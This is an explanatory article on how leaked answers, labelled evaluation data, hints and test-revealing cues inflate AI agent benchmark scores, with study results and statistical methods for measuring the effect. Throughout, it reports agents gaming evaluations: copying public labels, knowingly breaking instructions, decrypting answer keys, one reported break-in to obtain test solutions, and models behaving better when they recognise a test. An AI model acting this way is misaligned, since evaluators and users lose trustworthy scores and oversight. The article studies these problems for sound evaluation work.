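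The corrections are all under one point, too small to change a buyer's view of either model, but they show that reviewing transcripts once is not enough. Anthropic had a similar experience on HLE. It blocked known sources, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand, but a better detector later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

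### Labels in the workspace

Sometimes the user has already given the agent the answers, so it doesn't need to search for them. In machine learning, developers often keep a labelled evaluation file next to the code and ask an agent to improve the score on it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user keeps asking for a higher score. They also hid a second set of examples from the agent to check whether the improvements were real.

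In a pilot experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict a yes-or-no label from census records. Each agent received 600 training examples and 200 public evaluation examples, all with labels, while the researchers held back another 200. After each round, the simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one. In all ten runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut and reached 100% on the public examples. Accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first took the shortcut after 1.4 rounds on average, and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

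The main experiment used 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions, 13 models and up to 30 rounds per run. Chen and colleagues found exploitation on every task and in 403 of 1,326 runs (about 30%). Their conclusion gives a total of 462, but only 403 fits the rates they report for each model family. The rate was 61.0% for OpenAI's GPT models and 27.3% for Anthropic's Claude models. Models that did better on the hidden examples tended to exploit the labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds.

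The GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions. The Claude models more often trained on them, which produces a working model but makes the public score meaningless. GPT-5.4 judged which rounds were exploitative and agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true rate of exploitative rounds may be higher.

How much the user loses depends on what the agent would otherwise have built. On a task to locate characters in old Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 turned the labels into predictions and got a public score of 1.00 but scored 0.00 on the hidden pages. On a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the labels and got a public score of 1.00 and 0.97 on the hidden examples. When the researchers told it not to use the labels, it scored 0.97 on both, so copying them had inflated the public score but the program was about as good either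 way.

The wording of the requests mattered too. Agents first exploited the labels after an average of 19.7 rounds when encouraged politely, and after 4.1 when given demands such as "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!" With abusive messages, the average was 12.2 rounds, so harsher wording didn't always go with earlier exploitation.

Instructions had the largest effect. In a smaller comparison with 12 runs per prompt, agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs under the default prompt, in nine when told to treat the labels as a held-out test, and in one when explicitly forbidden to use them for training, tuning or prediction. The samples are small, but the drop from 12 runs to one is too large to dismiss. Much of the behaviour therefore came from agents trying to raise their score, as asked, without a clear rule against the easiest method.

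### Accident, permitted lookup and rule-breaking

These cases differ in what the agent did wrong, if anything. An agent that opens a configuration file and sees the solution has found the evaluator's mistake. CAISI allowed o3 to use the internet, and o3 used it to read newer code, which CAISI had not intended. An agent breaks a rule when it ignores an instruction or gets past a barrier. On the Japanese documents task, for example, Opus 4.6 reread the prompt about the held-out test, stated that it should not train on the labels, and then copied them into its submission.

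Decrypting BrowseComp's answer key is harder to classify. The agent was allowed to search the web and run code, but people encrypt answer keys to keep test-takers from reading them. The most serious case is unambiguous. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's solutions.

NIST argues that a measurement fails whenever the agent defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not it broke a stated rule or should have known better. It also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that respects the purpose of the task scores lower than one that doesn't. How the agent got the answer does matter when deciding what to fix. If a file leaked, the environment needs cleaning. If the agent looked up the answer in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the rule needs to be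 clearer or the route closed. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule in a test might also break one in deployment, and fixing the benchmark would not change that.

A deployed agent should often look things up. Suppose a company runs an old version of a library and asks an agent to fix a bug in it. If the library's developers have already fixed the bug, the agent should find their fix and either upgrade the library or copy the change. An agent that wrote its own patch without checking would waste time and might do a worse job. o3's method is good engineering in that setting, but SWE-bench puts the agent in the position of the library's own developers, who had no later version to consult.

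An agent assisting a doctor should search for treatment guidelines, but no website lists the correct diagnosis for the doctor's current patient. A real attacker can read about a known weakness in a program and use what others have published, but can't download the secret stored on a particular company's server. A walkthrough that includes the flag gives an agent the equivalent of that secret.

A developer who has finished evaluating a model may reasonably train the final version on every labelled example, including those used for evaluation. If an agent does this before the evaluation is finished, the user cannot get a valid score unless there are other labelled examples to test on.

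An evaluator who wants to allow lookup can therefore try to recreate what was available at the time. Epoch does this for code by cutting off the project history, and Han and colleagues do it for the web by limiting searches by date, although Perplexity's date filter can miss pages that lack a recorded date. Cursor prefers to build tests from private repositories, whose fixes haven't been published, so an agent can search the web as it would in deployment. If those tasks come from past changes, the evaluator still has to remove the later commits from the agent's copy of the repository.

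## Hints in the task and its surroundings

Even if evaluators block all access to the answer, a hint can narrow the search and make the task easier than it would be in real use. If the prompt names the faulty file, for example, the agent still has to work out the fix but doesn't have to find the file, which can be most of the work in a large project.

The weakest hint is that a solution exists, as it nearly always does in benchmark tasks. An agent that can assume this when debugging never has to consider that the code may be correct. If it can also assume there is exactly one bug, it can pick the most suspicious candidate and stop looking. The answer's form can also be a hint. Every answer on the AIME, the mathematics exam on which OpenAI tested o1, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can reject a fraction as a mistake. It couldn't safely do this on a mathematician's own problem,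 where the answer might be a fraction.

### One function instead of a thousand

Suppose one of a program's 1,000 functions contains a security flaw. In real use, a model has to search through all of them to find it. A tester can make this job much smaller by showing the model only the faulty function and asking whether it is vulnerable.

*VulAgent* (2025) reports realistic error rates for a system of language-model agents that look for vulnerabilities. For one common fault, the use of a null pointer, the system flagged 56.4% of the faulty functions and 25.6% of the sound ones. The table applies these rates to three tests.

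| What the model sees | Chance of catching the fault | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty function alone | 56.4% | 0 | 100% |
| One faulty and one sound function | 56.4% | 0.26 | 69% |
| All 1,000 functions | 56.4% | 256 | 0.2% |

The model is equally good in every row. The first row has no false alarms because every function in that test is vulnerable. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would score 100% on that test, well above VulAgent, but would flag all 1,000 functions in the real program.

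The figure of 256 false alarms may be too high, since a real program has many simple functions that are easy to clear. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave a reviewer with about ten false alarms for one real fault. Adding a sound function to the test, as in the second row, exposes a model that always answers "vulnerable", but it does not reproduce the work of searching a whole program.

### The files that the true fix changed

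In SWE-bench's "oracle" setting, Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files that the developers' fix had edited, which hinted at where the fix belonged. The models could not explore the code with tools, so the harness pasted files into the prompt. In the ordinary setting, a keyword-search method called BM25 chose the files whose words best matched the bug report. The researchers also tried cutting the "oracle" files down to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side.

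| Model | Files from keyword search | Files the fix edited | Edited lines and their surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.8% | – | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.2% | – | 1.1% |

Claude 2 solved more than twice as many tasks when given the files the fix had edited as when given files found by keyword search, and three times as many when given the right lines. One reason is that keyword search often missed the right files. Within a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, it retrieved all of them on about 40% of tasks and none on almost half.

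The hint also kept out irrelevant files. When the researchers raised the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, keyword search found all the right files in 46% of tasks instead of 26%. But Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, apparently because the harm from additional irrelevant files outweighed the benefit of finding the right ones.

Today's agents search the code themselves, so these numbers don't show what the hint would be worth to them. A simple model shows what its value depends on. Suppose an agent finds the right place with probability f and, once there, completes the task with probability e. It succeeds with probability f·e without the hint and e with it, so the oracle gap is

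e − f·e = e(1 − f).

The gap is small for an agent that searches well, because f is close to 1, and for an agent that can't do the rest of the task, because e is close to 0. Claude 2 was the second kind of agent. It solved only 4.8% of tasks even with the right files, so the hint could have added at most 4.8 points.

### Security tests with adjustable hints

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of help the agent gets across levels, each of which adds to the one before. The benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent has to produce an input that crashes the program as it was before the fix but does not crash the fixed version. It can run its attempts on the unfixed program and see what happens, as a security researcher could.

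| Level | What the agent receives | Who might have this in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unfixed code | Someone looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | Someone who has read a public report |
| 2 | The chain of function calls that led to a known crash | Someone with a complete bug report |
| 3 | The fix and the fixed code | Someone studying a published fix that many users haven't installed |

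GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues found that the extra information at levels 2 and 3 greatly raised its success rate.

The level 1 description helps an agent find a flaw and also identifies the flaw that counts, and both effects contribute to the 6-point gap between the first two levels. At level 0, an agent may find a real flaw other than the one being tested. That flaw is usually still present in the fixed version, so the input crashes both versions and earns nothing. The level 0 score therefore understates how often an agent can find some flaw. In the main experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version, and these led the researchers to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

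Of the 142 vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the model reproduced five without the description (level 0) and eight with it (level 1). Three extra successes are too few to show whether the description helps less on vulnerabilities the model could not have read about.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 and calls it the most realistic, because levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. But level 1 also contains some oracle information. GPT-4.1 wrote its descriptions from the messages that developers attached to their fixes, so the information comes from people who already understood the flaw. Wang and colleagues also removed tasks whose message covered more than one fix or was too vague about the flaw's location and cause, so the agent gets a clear account of a single flaw. Some public vulnerability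 reports are equally clear, but a user who reports that a program keeps crashing rarely knows the cause. Level 3, however, is the realistic level for an attacker who waits for fixes and then targets users who are slow to update.

Scores on CyberGym have risen far above those of 2025. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that extra training raised Qwen3.8-27B from 54.5% to 63.2%. Such scores are comparable with older ones only at the same level of hints, since adding one short description multiplied GPT-4.1's score by 2.7.

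*AgentCyberRange* (2026) applies the same design to attacks on simulated websites and networks. On the web tasks, the agent gets only the site's address at the first level and has to find as many vulnerabilities as it can. At the next level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the last level it learns the type of each vulnerability as well.

Giving agents a description of the vulnerability made almost no difference to their success on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best rates in the original 2025 experiments were 8.0% and 10.0% on two measures of success without a description, and 7.0% and 12.5% with one. Neither difference is larger than 2.5 points, which is the value of a single task. Those agents failed at nearly everything that came after finding the vulnerability, so the description could help them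 only a little. A small gap for a weak agent is therefore a poor guide to the gap for its successor, which may be much better at using the same hint.

### The dispute over AISLE's tests

In April 2026, a location hint was central to a dispute over how advanced Anthropic's newest model was. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model, and reported that it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested eight small or cheap models on the same flaw. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight found it when he gave them the faulty function, isolated from the rest of its project, and an explanation of where its data came from.

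Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes more from the system around the model than from the model itself. He also said his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full search, because they had received the right function and often further hints.

Two days later, Fort added a test on the repaired function, after a reader found that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in it. He ran six models three times each on the faulty code and three times each on the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. They were right in 24 of 36 runs, or 67%, while answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored 50%. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right in all six of its runs. The original result of eight out of eight could not distinguish it from the three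 models that reported a vulnerability in the repaired code every time.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much isolating the function had helped. Semgrep ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the faulty function alone. The table shows how many runs identified the FreeBSD flaw for each of four of the models.

| Model | Whole file, as main finding | Whole file, as secondary finding | Function alone |
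|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Semgrep concluded that discovery is far harder than verification and that finding a known flaw means little unless false alarms are also counted. Its summary that no model found the flaw in the whole file is a little harsh, since GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two runs and Opus reached it in seven after starting with a different one. The figures for the function alone are slightly generous, because naming the right function is trivial when the prompt contains only one. Gemini was credited with all eight of its successes without identifying a mechanism that Opus and GPT-5.4 both found.

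The hint was not always enough. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, Gemini failed in all eight runs even when shown only the function. Opus gave the complete explanation in one run and most of it in the other seven.

Fort had argued in advance that a good system narrows the search by itself, so a model inside it would be given isolated code anyway. This is a fair point about how such products work, but it requires evidence that the system can narrow the search. In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to show this with a simple scanner. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. On the whole 1,653-line file, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. The extra review seems to have removed most of the false alarms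 about that flaw. The test did not count false alarms about anything else in the file.

A single file is still a strong hint, because FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, so Fort ran the scanner on the entire kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he examined the 30 or 40 with the highest confidence scores. He reports that a number of them were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model use.

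The kernel scan is much better evidence for Fort's view than the isolated function was. It shows that a cheap model can find real bugs without anyone pointing to the right code, but not that it would find as many bugs as Mythos, or as serious ones. Fort argues that many adequate models looking everywhere can beat one brilliant model that has to choose where to look. But wider coverage produces more false alarms, and a reviewer who reads only the top 40 findings will miss any real flaw that the scanner ranks lower.

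### Simulated users and a program's internal state

Agents can also receive hints during the run. Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer. Its prompt contains the whole case, and it may include details in its messages that a real customer wouldn't think to mention. Suppose a traveller wants to change a flight and has a voucher that expires today. The agent should ask whether the traveller has any vouchers, but it doesn't need to if the simulated traveller's first message mentions the voucher.

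If the agent asks the right question in 60% of conversations and completes 90% of the bookings once it has the facts, then by the earlier formula it succeeds 54% of the time with a traveller who waits to be asked. With one who volunteers everything, it succeeds 90% of the time. The 36-point difference comes entirely from the conversations in which the agent fails to ask.

Agents that operate software can get a similar advantage when a harness gives them a program's internal data instead of a picture of the screen. In a game, that data could include the exact position of every object, even those hidden from a player. On a web page, it could include the entries in a menu that hasn't been opened yet. The agent then has less to perceive and explore.

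Whether the code or data behind a screen is oracle information depends on the product. An agent built into a browser can normally read a page's code, so a test can fairly supply it. An agent that controls an old accounting program through a remote desktop sees only an image of the screen, so its score on a test that gave it the program's internal data would overstate how well it will do in deployment.

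### Hints that reveal the test

Some hints suggest to an agent that it is being tested. They matter most when evaluators are measuring behaviour, such as whether an agent takes a shortcut that it knows its user would not want. An agent that recognises such a test can work out that it is supposed to avoid the shortcut.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 shortly after Anthropic released it in November 2026. The test used a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious way to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

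| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A safety evaluator who used the labelled version would report that Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 7% of the time. A user's own project has no such label, so if it offered the same shortcut, 34% would be the better estimate. The label also exaggerates the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the label, and 7.6 times as often with it.

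A score can be misleading even when the evaluator doesn't announce the test, because the model may recognise it anyway. If Fable 5.2 recognised a test unaided in half of its runs and then behaved as it did with the label, the measured rate would be 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 34%, or about 20%. The rate in real use may be higher than 34%, since a honeypot looks artificial and the model may have recognised it in some of the unlabelled runs.

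This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice called the work very tentative. In other tests described in the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable exploited the scorer on an ordinary programming task with known weaknesses, so its good record on the honeypots may be partly because it recognised them.

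Agents can recognise a test without an explicit label, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an agent that inferred from the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of the institute's work that it was in an evaluation.

In its own safety tests, Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested by examining its internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed test awareness connected to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives little estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% may include runs in which awareness influenced a harmless choice, so it does not measure how often the model would otherwise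 have misbehaved.

Some evidence suggests that test awareness often has little effect on behaviour. Anthropic made its test scenarios more realistic, which cut awareness of the test by a median of 47.3% across its Claude models. For most models, the rate of misbehaviour stayed broadly the same. This is evidence against the idea that models usually behave well in tests only because they recognise them as tests, but it doesn't rule that out for a particular model. The models also still showed plenty of awareness, and the more realistic scenarios made opportunities to misbehave less prominent, which could have hidden a rise in the underlying tendency to misbehave.

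A hint about the test can also make an agent look worse. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a team of agents reviewing code that contained a serious, deliberately planted flaw. Three reviewing agents found the flaw, but the agent coordinating them decided not to have it fixed. The code was in a directory called "vulnfactory", and the coordinator had concluded that the flaw was planted for research. In runs after the company renamed the directory "work", the agents fixed the flaw.

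This is one vendor's account of one case. The researchers found the cause only by reading the agent's reasoning, and without it they might have reported that the agent was unreliable at fixing security flaws. They now recommend giving directories and projects neutral names and checking everything the tools display during a run. A project named after a known vulnerability would reveal both that the agent is being tested and what to look for. Even with neutral names, an agent may notice that a program is suspiciously short or that nothing else uses the feature under review.

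## Measuring how much of a score rests on oracle information

An evaluator can measure how much one of these channels adds to a score by running the same tasks with the channel open and then closed. The evaluator can also leave it open, read the transcripts, and exclude passes that relied on forbidden information. The two methods can give widely different results. If an agent looks up a fix it could have written itself, a transcript reviewer will exclude the pass, but the agent will still pass when the channel is closed.

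### Running every task twice

The evaluator closes one channel, such as the web or the verdict after each submission, and keeps the model, prompt, tools, scorer and limits on time and attempts the same. The agent attempts every task with the channel open and with it closed, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and the evaluator compares the results task by task.

The budget should be the same with and without oracle information. If the agent gets five revisions with verdicts, it should also get five without them. Removing a search tool also changes more than the oracle information, because the agent loses access to documentation as well as answers. Blocking only the pages that contain answers gives a cleaner comparison, if the evaluator can identify those pages.

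This method measures only the channel that the evaluator closes, so it misses memorised answers. It can also miss a channel's effect when another channel supplies the same information. If the agent can read a fix both in the project's history and on the web, closing one may not change the score because the agent uses the other. An evaluator who suspects this should close both and then reopen each in turn.

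### The gap and its standard error

For each task, let d be the share of runs that succeed with the channel open minus the share that succeed with it closed. The estimated oracle gap is d̄, the average of d over all n tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired scores like these:

SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

With one run per condition, d is 1 for a task solved only with help, −1 for a task solved only without it, and 0 for the rest. Suppose 100 tasks come out like this:

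| | Solved without help | Failed without help |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with help** | 58 | 14 |
| **Failed with help** | 4 | 24 |

The agent scores 72% with help and 62% without, a gap of (14 − 4)/100, or 10 points. The sum in the formula is 18 − 10²/100 = 17, so the standard error is √(17/9,900), or 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 18 points.

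If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 72% and 62% as results from two unrelated tests, the standard error would be 6.6 points. The interval would run from −3 to 23, too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because many tasks are easy for the agent in both conditions or hard in both.

Unless the help misled the agent, luck explains the four tasks it solved only without help, and probably some of the 14 as well. Counting only the 14 would therefore overstate the gap.

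McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain the whole difference. If the help had no effect, each of the 18 tasks that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur 3.1% of the time. This exact test is conservative when few tasks change, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half weight and gives 1.9% here. For the BackendForge comparison, where hidden-test feedback added five solved tasks and lost none, the exact test gives 6.3% and the mid-p version 3.1%.

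Repeating the runs reduces random error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their calculations imply that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

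In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated runs cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

The formula also works with averaged runs, but ten runs of 100 tasks still count as 100 tasks, not 1,000. Even those 100 may not be independent if several come from the same software project, since one later release can reveal the fixes for all of them. Miller gives a correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

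### Cursor's reruns

Cursor reran two coding benchmarks after removing the repositories' history and restricting network access, the controls described earlier. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Restricted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
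| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest listed effort), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions changed the ranking on Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 3 points in the standard harness but trailed it by more than 4 in the restricted one. They also cut Opus 4.8's apparent gain over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0.

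Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent, Composer 2.5 is its own model, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the study also reports a result unfavorable to Cursor: Composer had the largest drop, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

Two benchmarks provide separate evidence that oracle information raises scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after removing later commits. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of video games, four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when the network was open, and all four scored higher than they did with it closed.

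The size of the gap depends on the harness as well as the model. Opus 4.7 lost at most 5.1 points on Multilingual in Cursor's runs, even though Cursor closed two channels and *Claw-SWE-Bench* closed only one. Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Cursor's copies of the test environments predated SWE-bench's fix for the history leak, so the gap might be smaller with current copies. Because Cursor closed both channels together, readers can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

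Cursor also had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would reduce the score from 87.1% to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% in the restricted harness. If it still solved the tasks that weren't flagged, it also solved roughly three quarters of the flagged tasks without the known fix.

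### Reading transcripts and reclassifying passes

A transcript review starts with a written rule about which information the agent may not use, with examples of what is and isn't allowed. AI reviewers then read every transcript and flag possible violations, and people check the flags. Finally, the evaluator decides which flagged passes depended on the forbidden information, counts them as failures and recalculates the score.

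CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three reviewer models. Each model receives the rule, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, and rates its confidence in each suspected violation from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

The choice of which passes to remove affects the new score most. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work with simulated users, treats a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict, so a pass still counts if the attempt was blocked. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a much blunter rule for agents whose settings can't disable certain commands. The rule fails any successful run that used either of two commands for viewing a project's history, even if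 the agent read only old commits that a developer would also have had.

Transcript review can show how the agent got an answer, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's work. But it can't show what the agent would have done without the answer. It also misses information that leaves no visible trace, and reviewers overlook some cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checks its automated reviewer against known examples to estimate how many cases it misses, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives the resulting rates only as lower bounds. Asking the models is no substitute, since they described their attempts as wrong less than half the time.

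Comparing runs that used an answer with runs that didn't is also an unreliable way to measure the gap. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of runs in which they retrieved the fix and 71% of runs in which they never used the network. As with the leaked medical questions, one group of tasks may have been easier than the other, so the 25-point difference could understate or overstate the benefit of retrieving the fix. The researchers discarded all pass rates from runs with web access.

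### Twenty-two models told not to cheat

In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published *Every Model Cheats*, a review of transcripts from Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. One prompt did not mention cheating, the standard one asked the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the severe one listed forbidden actions and warned that a correct answer obtained through them would count as a failure.

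| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes without signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The standard results cover 21 models because one model's run was invalid. Without an instruction, the models passed 210 runs, and the reviewers flagged 78 of those passes. Excluding the flagged passes lowers the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute this whole 15-point difference to cheating, which assumes that the models would have failed every flagged puzzle if they had worked honestly.

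Reclassifying flagged passes as failures can understate what a model can do without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles without an instruction, but the reviewers flagged 11 of those passes, so reclassification lowered its score to 8 of 23 (35%). Under the standard instruction, it passed 20 puzzles (87%), and the reviewers found no signs of cheating.

A better estimate of what cheating added is the difference between the original pass rate and the clean rate under an instruction. For the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, the rate falls from 42.4% to 36.0% under the standard instruction, or 6.4 points. Under the severe instruction, it falls 7.1 points across all 22 models. Both drops are less than half of the original 15 points.

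This estimate is also imperfect because an instruction leaves the channel open, and eight models still had flagged passes under the severe instruction. A severe instruction might also deter an agent from legitimate research. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles by chance. The change for Opus 4.8 is much larger than that, but many of the differences for other models are not.

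The AI judge often missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The researchers therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. The judge sorted out the program's false alarms, and a person decided the unresolved cases. The researchers did not independently measure the judge's accuracy before the study.

### Why the published rates differ so much

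Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs at CAISI, which is part of NIST. The Meerkat study by Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) reports 3.4%, and Dreadnode reports 37.1%.

| Study | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 0.3% | Runs solved by cheating | All runs |
| Meerkat, 3.4% | 16 passes obtained by cheating | 464 successful runs |
| Dreadnode, 37.1% | 78 passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes, with no instruction |

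The rates differ partly because their denominators differ. Dreadnode's 78 flagged passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs without an instruction, which is the figure comparable to NIST's 0.3% of all runs. If NIST's agents had solved a fifth of their tasks, that 0.3% would be 1.5% of successful runs, close to Meerkat's figure.

The studies also set different standards of proof. NIST counted a case only when a person had confirmed that the agent succeeded by cheating. Dreadnode flagged a pass if the agent had tried to cheat at any point, such as by searching for a particular puzzle, whether or not the attempt supplied the answer.

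The models also differed. NIST's newest was GPT-5, from 2025, while most of Dreadnode's were more recent. Only DeepSeek R1-0528 appears in both Cybench analyses, and neither found a puzzle that it had solved by cheating. *What Does a Harness Buy?* shows how much the model can matter. DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the fix in 312 of 439 runs with network access (71%), while Claude models did so in 4 of 445 (under 1%).

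NIST's CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, and its average partly reflects which models it ran most often. Dreadnode used only medium-difficulty puzzles and ran every model the same number of times. Dreadnode also gave agents dedicated web-search tools, whereas CAISI found agents reaching the web through general coding tools.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain the low cheating rate NIST found, because NIST's CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

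Rates vary just as widely outside Cybench. An audit of an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, found that 31% of runs had retrieved the original change. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs with network access. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also allowed web access, but reports that a manual check found no cheating and that under 1% of tool calls used the web.

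No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Running NIST's models in Dreadnode's harness, with the same reviewers, would separate the effect of the models from the rest. Until someone does this, a published rate is a poor guide to the rate for any other combination of model, task and harness.

### Errors that make an agent look worse

Cutting off internet access can block legitimate work. CAISI found that agents most often used the internet to install software packages, and that on security tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. It now runs coding tasks offline but lets agents on security tasks install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Even on coding tasks, a bug report may contain a link or an image that the agent needs to understand the problem.

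A package that fails to install can look like an oracle gap. In the 100-task example, the evaluator can check for this by reading the transcripts of the 14 tasks the agent solved only with the network open. If missing packages caused three of the failures with the network closed, the evaluator should install them in advance and rerun all the tasks in both conditions. Rerunning only those three would give the agent extra chances on tasks it had failed.

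Reviewers can also wrongly reject passes that an agent earned. CAISI's AI reviewers initially mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly on security puzzles, where designers hide flags in many ways. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, and clearer task rules reduced false alarms further.

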